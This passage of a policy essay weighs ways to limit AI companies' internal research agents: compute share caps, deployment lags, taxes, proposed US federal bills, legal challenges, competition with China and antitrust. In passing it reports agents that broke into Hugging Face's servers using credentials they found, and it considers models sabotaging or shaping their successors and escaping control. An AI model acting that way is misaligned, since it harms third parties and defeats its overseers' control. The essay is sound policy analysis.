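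Their rule still helps show what a percentage cap does over time. The cap lowers the amount of research computing power once, and afterwards that amount grows as fast as the fleet. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 15% of the fleet next year is about as much as 64% of it now, so the capped company's research computing power would stay about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. This estimate leaves out the help AI gives to its own development, but the delay is about the same as the one Larsen and Dean found. If fleets grew only 2.5-fold a year, the company would be 19 months behind.

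To slow progress permanently, a regulator would have to keep tightening the cap. If the fleet quadruples every year, halving the growth rate of research computing power would require a cap of 15% in the first year, 7.5% in the second and under 4% in the third.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much research needs large amounts of computing power. Peter Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that were used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computation each one took to develop and how powerful the hardware was, then examined how caps would have affected them. Barnett is sceptical about what compute caps can achieve alone.

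Barnett also found that among improvements that used significant resources, the amount required doubled each year. A fixed cap would therefore gradually put more of them out of reach, but a 15% share of a fleet that quadruples every year grows faster than the requirement. The catalogue doesn't cover reinforcement learning or agents, which may need different amounts of computing power. It does suggest that progress in the first months under a cap could slow less than the models predict, if researchers turned to ideas that need little computing power, which they had neglected while chips were plentiful.

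### A cap, a lag or both

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the cap with two rules that limit which models may do AI research. A lag of a given number of months allows only models at least that old, or newer models no more capable than those were. A freeze bars models above a fixed level of capability. Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as lags or freezes, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine a cap with a limit on which models may do research.

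The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving computing power, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessment. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a lag of nine months, about twenty times as long as Anthropic's current wait.

A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, however much AI contributes to the work. A lag, such as Anthropic's wait, has little effect until each new model greatly speeds up work on the next. When the AI Futures Project modelled its nine-month lag against limits on computing power, the lag allowed faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. This favours the lag, because the group thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own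 development much also have less reason to oppose a lag, since on their view it would hardly slow research.

A long lag also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor. It could also reverse the present order by letting the public use models before their developers use them for research, which would give outsiders time to find a model's faults first.

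The two rules also allow different numbers of copies. Under a nine-month lag, the illustrative company could run all 427,000 research agents, but only on an old model. Under the 15% cap, it could run 100,000 agents on the newest model. Under both rules, it could run 100,000 agents on the old model, and rapid improvement in new models would not immediately make the agents more productive.

Both the cap and the lag require someone to decide what counts as capabilities research, either for each job on the company's chips (the cap) or for each use of a recent model (the lag). Small errors matter less under the cap, because a few mislabelled jobs barely change a percentage, while under the lag one agent running a forbidden model could make an important discovery. But only the cap requires someone to convert chips into common units and estimate how much hardware is idle.

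The August proposal also identified a limitation that caps and lags share. If a company discovers that its model is trying to shape its successor's goals, people want the model taken out of use until they understand the problem, not run on fewer chips. Requiring companies to show that each use is safe could produce that result, and would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it would depend on the judgement of an assessor, whom companies could lobby and a hostile government could use against a company it disliked. A percentage cap applies equally to every company, and a breach is easier to prove.

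The Institute for Progress would encourage companies to move computing power elsewhere only after automated AI research had passed its threshold for severe risk. Dean and Larsen would rather build the reporting system now, because companies would need time to test it before anyone could enforce a limit.

### Calero's cap and tax

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero proposes a limit in absolute terms, with a tax below it. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, and asks which tools would work best if it were.

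Calero recommends three restrictions on computing power. A hard cap would limit the total that each company may use for research and development in a year. Just below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional unit more expensive. Small companies would pay nothing, because the tax would begin only above a certain amount. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would prevent a company from putting its whole allowance into one model.

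Suppose the hard cap allows 15,000 chips, each costing $20,000 a year to run. The first 5,000 are untaxed, the next 5,000 are taxed at 20% of their running cost, and the last 5,000 at 100%. A company that used its full allowance would pay $120 million in tax on top of $300 million in running costs. It would use the last 5,000 chips only for research worth at least twice what they cost to run.

Calero favours a cap where harm might come suddenly past some point, as when a model escapes control, and a tax where harm grows gradually, as when society struggles to keep up with new abilities. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. But it becomes less effective as companies become willing to pay more, and a regulator can't know in advance how much research a given rate will prevent.

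Unlike Dean and Larsen's percentage, an absolute cap doesn't allow more research as the fleet grows. With 100,000 chips, a 15% share and a cap of 15,000 chips allow the same amount of research. With 400,000, the percentage allows 60,000 chips, while the absolute cap still allows 15,000. The absolute cap therefore keeps the allowance from recovering within a year or so, but someone has to choose the number and defend it. A percentage also gives a larger company a larger allowance, so a company could do more research without exceeding its share by buying more chips and using most of them to serve customers.

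Both versions of the cap are measured in computing power, so neither fixes the number of copies. Calero would count arithmetic operations, including those in failed experiments, because hours of chip time are easier to manipulate. That would stop a company from gaining extra research by using faster chips that count as slower ones, but the company could still use better software to run more agents on the same number of operations.

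The training-run cap is only a supplement because final training runs use about a tenth of research computing power, according to an estimate for one company in one year. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work that improves algorithms, which a cap on large training runs would not limit. Calero keeps the cap as protection against a company that hides its other research, because a large run is much harder to disguise.

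Calero expects some of the same evasions that Dean and Larsen do. A company might relabel its research as inference, or split into several legal entities, each with a full allowance, so the rules would have to count related companies as one. For a rough check, a regulator could subtract a company's inference from its total computing power and compare the remainder with the amount it reported as research. In doubtful cases, Calero would count any computing power or model access that the company controls and whose results help its research. That would cover an outside firm that generates training data under the company's direction.

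Companies could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case for faster progress. This would give them a commercial reason to invest in safety, since a convincing argument would let them use more of their chips for capabilities research. But safety would then depend heavily on the judgment of whoever approved the argument. A mistake like the one in OpenAI's September 2026 safety case could raise a company's cap when faster progress was unsafe.

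Lifting a cap is also risky. Chips and algorithms keep improving while the cap is in place, so the gap between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do widens. Calero calls this gap an overhang. A company under a 15% cap could return to using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research within days of the cap's removal by taking chips back from customers. Its research computing power would more than quadruple. Calero therefore prefers gradually rising limits over a pause with a fixed end. A six-month pause that ended before AI reached the most dangerous levels would add little time at those levels, and could reduce that time if companies then rushed to catch up.

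Caps on individual companies would also mainly restrain the leaders, as Calero acknowledges, and let the companies behind them narrow the gap. The effect between countries may be smaller than it appears. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones, but probably not eliminate it.

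## Proposed American federal laws and the objection about China

A company that adopts a limit on its own can drop it at any time. Congress could bind every American developer, and by December 2026 its members had made several proposals on frontier AI. None appears to set a maximum number of internal copies, but two would give officials powers broad enough to impose one, at least temporarily.

### Three bills that would create a regulator

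*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. The three differ a good deal on internal use.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support. The July version (House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to use a model internally. The developer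 would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. The state laws impose similar duties, but their clause on reviewing safeguards applies only to "extensive" internal use. The federal bill omits that word, so a company could not postpone its review by calling its use limited.

The FRONTIER Act is much stricter than state laws about reporting incidents. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if nobody was hurt. California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack, but the FRONTIER Act almost certainly would have. It might also have covered the GitHub post, though the bill doesn't define loss of control.

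The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. Its staff would have access to unredacted records, examine internal use as well as releases, and report at least every six months. They could recommend corrective action, which might include running fewer copies, and the regulator would set rules for when such action became compulsory.

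The proposed standard is fairly permissive because a company has to reduce catastrophic risk only until a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If a verifier weighed both in money, a model with $1 trillion in expected benefits would pass despite a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, since the expected harm is only $500 billion.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict internal use by emergency order. An order could apply to any part of that use, to particular people or purposes, or only where a company lacked specified safeguards. The wording doesn't rule out a limit on the number of copies. The Secretary could presumably allow 10,000 copies for security work, forbid capabilities research, and lift both restrictions once the company had working monitors. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, says a provisional order could last about 45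 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined much as in the state laws, by 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Agents that had escaped and begun attacking hospitals might meet that test. A million copies improving the company's next model probably would not, because the danger would build up over months and nobody could point to a particular imminent incident.

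The draft SAFE AI Act addresses that slower danger. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

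Computing power is clearly an input, so CAISI could probably use this authority to impose a compute share cap. Research agents are arguably an input too, since they supply labour. The oversight clause could also limit copies. If CAISI required one qualified person for every 100 agents doing capabilities research, a company with 2,000 qualified people could run up to 200,000 such agents. Under the quoted wording, however, companies specify the bounds, so the clause's effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a figure that was too generous.

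Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold before CAISI could set its first bound.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would not by itself stop a company from running a million copies of an unreleased model internally.

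### Narrower proposals and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, which began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

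Two other bills are mainly meant to collect information. According to Representative Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how AI systems develop later models. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require reports about models that companies use only internally. According to Fist and colleagues, the models covered include one that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up AI research. The "unprompted" condition could exclude a great deal, because agents usually do research when told to.

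Anthropic has drafted its own bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

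Six weeks after that draft became public, Amodei asked for more than it contained. In the November essay that announced the 14-day wait, he also called for a law requiring companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it internally. He supported outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. A risk assessment before internal use is much better timed than an order in an emergency, because the company hasn't yet given the model authority over its systems. However, the assessment would have to cover the planned scale of use to address the number of copies. Approval for fifty employees to use a model one session at a time should not also permit each of them to start a thousand agents.

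Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI more intelligent than people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders has proposed 20 years in prison for anyone who develops it. Such a ban prohibits a result, so a company could run any number of copies until it came close to superintelligence, and it might not know how close it was.

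| Proposal | Rules for internal use | Could officials limit the number of copies? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Published framework, quarterly summaries, outside verification for the largest developers | Temporarily, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests before internal deployment | Probably, through bounds on inputs or required oversight |
| MONITOR Act | The licence applies to release | Not through the licence |
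| AI Kill Switch Act | None for models kept inside the company | Only for systems offered to others |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing and regular outside evaluation | A judge could halt a model at Commerce's request |

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves. The accord he signed with the leading companies in September is voluntary. The White House has since given developers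 until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

### Regulating the company

Most of these proposals apply their main duties to particular models, which works poorly for internal use. Internal models change constantly, and a company can give one a thousand times as much inference compute without producing anything it would call a new model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies instead. The rules would cover a developer based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research, and would address its conduct as a whole.

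Such rules would cover internal use without a special clause, because running copies is part of what the company does whether or not it releases the model. A regulator could ask how many agent-hours all the company's models used last month, or which agents could start training runs. It would not have to establish that a model had been "deployed" or "put into service", the question that makes the EU AI Act hard to apply.

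Whether a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year on research and sells nothing is covered depends on the financial test. The state laws would not treat it as a large developer because they test only revenue. The FRONTIER Act would not either, because it requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against the laboratory. Anthropic's framework would cover it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies to developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion.

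Size is a crude guide to danger. A rule based on spending could burden a large company whose agents only do low-risk work, such as writing advertisements, and miss a small group with stolen weights. Such a rule works best when regulators use it to decide whom to inspect and rely on other evidence to decide what a company may do.

The framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal published in October goes furthest. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter, as national banks do, and Congress itself would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter could easily include conditions on how many copies of a model a company runs internally. But the framework doesn't define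 "AI company", and few members of Congress are likely to want to vote on individual firms every ten years.

### Challenges in court

A company challenging a limit on its research would probably first dispute the agency's authority to impose it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have interpreted unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to the agency. If the Commerce Department relied on a general power to set safety standards to cap the number of copies, it might well lose. The SAFE draft's mention of inputs would help the department's case, and a clause naming computing power and the number of copies would help more.

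The company could also argue that Congress had given the agency too much power with too little guidance. This argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on that ground since 1935 and rejected such a challenge in 2025. The agency's duty to give reasons for its rules may be a bigger obstacle. Courts set aside arbitrary rules, so an agency that allowed 10,000 copies would need evidence for choosing that number over 20,000. Good evidence would be hard to find, because METR is still unsure what limits progress inside Anthropic.

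A company could also challenge a limit under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Running a model on a company's own chips looks much more like conduct than speech, and governments already restrict experiments with dangerous materials. A flat limit on copies or computing power would be the easiest to defend. If a rule permitted safety research but restricted capabilities research, a company could object that the government was favouring one research subject over another. The government could reply that it was regulating a dangerous activity and leaving everyone free to write about it.

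Government evaluators raise different legal problems. The Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business that objects, except in closely regulated industries. In *Cedar Point Nursery* (2021) it held that giving outsiders a right to enter private property can require compensation, but it left room for inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit. Congress could therefore make evaluators' access easier to defend in court by making it a condition of a licence to operate frontier models.

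### The case against limits

Opponents have good reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The leading companies know more about frontier models than any official does, they help write the bills, and they can afford compliance departments that a newcomer can't. Licences and compulsory evaluations could protect their position. They could also lobby for a cap just above what they already planned to use and get credit for restraint. The danger is smaller if a limit on internal use applies only to the largest developers, since newcomers would be exempt. It would return if the threshold stayed fixed while costs rose and newcomers grew large enough to cross it.

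Misuse of the regulator's power may be the stronger objection. An official who can ration a company's research has power over the company. Under the House of Representatives' July text, the Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision on an emergency order. The Secretary serves at the President's pleasure, doesn't need the agreement of the official in charge of AI security, and could restrict one developer while leaving its competitors untouched. The federal government has already put pressure on a single company. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

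Anthropic's proposal to make the Commerce Department seek a judge's approval seems to address this danger, but getting approval takes time. In July, agents found Hugging Face credentials one day and broke into its servers the next. It might be better to let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge's approval to continue beyond a few days.

Some opponents would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how many copies to run. A company knows far more than a regulator about its own agents, and the threat of large enough damages should make it careful. The SAFE draft itself would hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Liability could work well for an ordinary break-in, because the victim can sue and the company can afford to pay.

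Liability works less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a plan to expand internal copies has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. Liability also gives nobody a claim while agents are only speeding up the development of a more dangerous model, and by the time someone could sue, a limit would be too late.

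Any limit would mean a serious loss of benefits, and the loss grows as models become more capable. If a year's AI research would lead to treatments that save 100,000 lives annually, a six-month delay means about 50,000 deaths that earlier treatment would have prevented. Those deaths matter as much as deaths from an accident. For reasons like these, the Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that nobody should take a decision to slow AI lightly. The argument is strongest against a ceiling on all internal copies, which would hold back security and medical work too. A limit on capabilities research would leave current models free for such work, and a compute share cap would give them more chips.

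### Preparing now and acting past a threshold

The Institute for Progress takes a position between these opponents and the supporters of immediate limits. It would set thresholds now but have the government act only if automated AI research passed one. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, write that the companies racing to automate AI development seem increasingly worried about what will happen if they succeed. The institute considers rapid progress towards full automation plausible, but is less sure how much it would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. It also fears that a frightened public could demand something worse than a careful limit, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

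Fist and colleagues therefore set five conditions for any intervention. It should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should not slow the spread of existing AI. It should have few downsides even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A simple ceiling on internal copies would fail the first condition, because it would restrict agents fixing bugs as much as agents designing the next model.

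Their 23 recommendations include giving the government more expertise, developing technology to verify agreements and preparing society to recover from disruption. They want companies to voluntarily publish more about the science of AI progress. They want Congress to require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, provide documents that set out how models should behave, and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. They would let companies report particularly sensitive details to the government confidentially.

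This is a sensible programme for someone who doubts that limits are needed yet, but its timing is a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have 180 days to write its first rules, and companies would have a year before their frameworks were due. The SAFE draft would take longer. If Congress waited for a model to cross the threshold before passing a law, the limit could arrive several generations of models too late. To prepare properly, Congress would have to grant the power now and specify the conditions for using it.

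### The lead over China

AP reports that Trump regards AI as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Many opponents of limits fear that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them, and developers beyond the reach of American law will then have the most powerful models.

The objection is weak against most reporting duties. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that publishing a safety policy and testing for dangerous abilities cost very little compared with a training run. Much of the FRONTIER Act consists of duties like these. Limits on research agents or computing power need closer scrutiny, because they are meant to slow research.

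ChinaTalk examined such limits in December 2026. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch AI counts from public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to that figure to estimate the true American lead.

Chinese companies also gain from following closely behind American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and pick up techniques that American companies have already tested. They can also buy training data for much less than the leaders paid a few months earlier. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation closes about half of that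 lead, though this estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would cost the United States a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips does not give up half its lead. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, the institute's two figures imply:

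lead without copying = 13 months × log(advantage) ÷ log(16)

A cap that cut American companies' share for capabilities research from 64% to 15% would reduce a 16-fold advantage to 3.75-fold, if Chinese companies kept using 64%. The result would then depend on copying, which might recover half of the lead, whatever its size, or a fixed 6.5 months.

| American advantage in research computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months |
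|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (no cap) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 3.75 times (15% cap) | 6.2 months | 3.1 months | None |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | None |

Under a 15% cap, then, American companies might keep about half of their present lead or lose it altogether. ChinaTalk's conclusion still holds in the sense that Chinese companies could not pull ahead by copying alone, since nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. They would need better methods of their own, and ChinaTalk doubts that they would find them faster, because companies with more chips can run more experiments. But a cap this strict would leave little room for error. The lead would not disappear immediately, and tighter controls on chips or distillation could recover some of it.

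American companies are already making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. However, customers can still see many of the actions a coding agent takes. Chinese companies seem to have copied coding abilities most, and automated AI research depends on those abilities. In February Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese companies. Roughly 13 million of them came from MiniMax, whose campaign concentrated on coding agents.

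A release delay postpones when Chinese companies can start learning from a new model, while the American developer continues its own research. The seven-month public gap and the two extra months inside the company make a true gap of nine months. If American companies held each model back for another six months and Chinese companies lost three months of progress as a result, the public gap would shrink to four months, but the true gap would widen to twelve. If Chinese companies lost the full six months, the public gap would stay at seven months and the true gap would reach fifteen. A delay therefore protects the lead better than a compute limit does, but it doesn't limit internal copies.

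A permanent slowdown uses up a lead gradually. By the earlier estimate, a 90-day waiting period would lengthen a 120-day generation by up to 30%. At 30%, American companies would make a little over nine months' progress in a year, and a rival at full speed would close a seven-month gap in about two and a half years. With a 14-day wait, closing it would take about 13 years. These figures are pessimistic, because a rival that depends on copying would slow down too. But if the gap were only three months, the 90-day wait would use it up in about a year.

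ChinaTalk takes its findings as support for American regulation without a prior agreement with China. That seems right for waiting periods of a few weeks and for rules on authority, monitoring and testing. A deep cut in research computing power would be a gamble if it lasted for years, and the government would need to use the time it gained to negotiate.

### Agreements among companies

Companies could agree on a common limit themselves, as the legislators who wrote the three state laws urged in September, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to restrict output is one of the clearest violations. Anyone who suffers harm to their business or property from such an agreement can sue for three times the damage.

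A shared limit on internal copies would restrict research rather than sales, but antitrust law covers competition in both. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. Good intentions are also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they justified a shared cap by saying that racing makes AI unsafe.

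A company may still restrain itself independently. Anthropic's 14-day wait should raise no antitrust problem if Anthropic adopted it without an understanding that its rivals would do the same. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. The President's signature on the September accord gives them limited protection, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful unless Congress has provided for it. The accord probably needs little protection, since it mainly concerns auditing, but a shared limit on research agents would need much more.

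Congress is considering a narrow exception for security. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in July that would let developers share information about distillation and other threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. Developers could use it to warn one another about a way for models to escape a sandbox, but it doesn't appear to let them agree to halve the number of research agents they each run.

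An exemption for that purpose could cover only those limits on capabilities research that a federal agency had approved in advance. An independent auditor could collect each company's figures, so that rivals would not learn one another's research plans or have an excuse to discuss prices. The exemption would also need an end date. Without one, companies might keep a limit long after it had stopped improving safety, to avoid the expense of competing.
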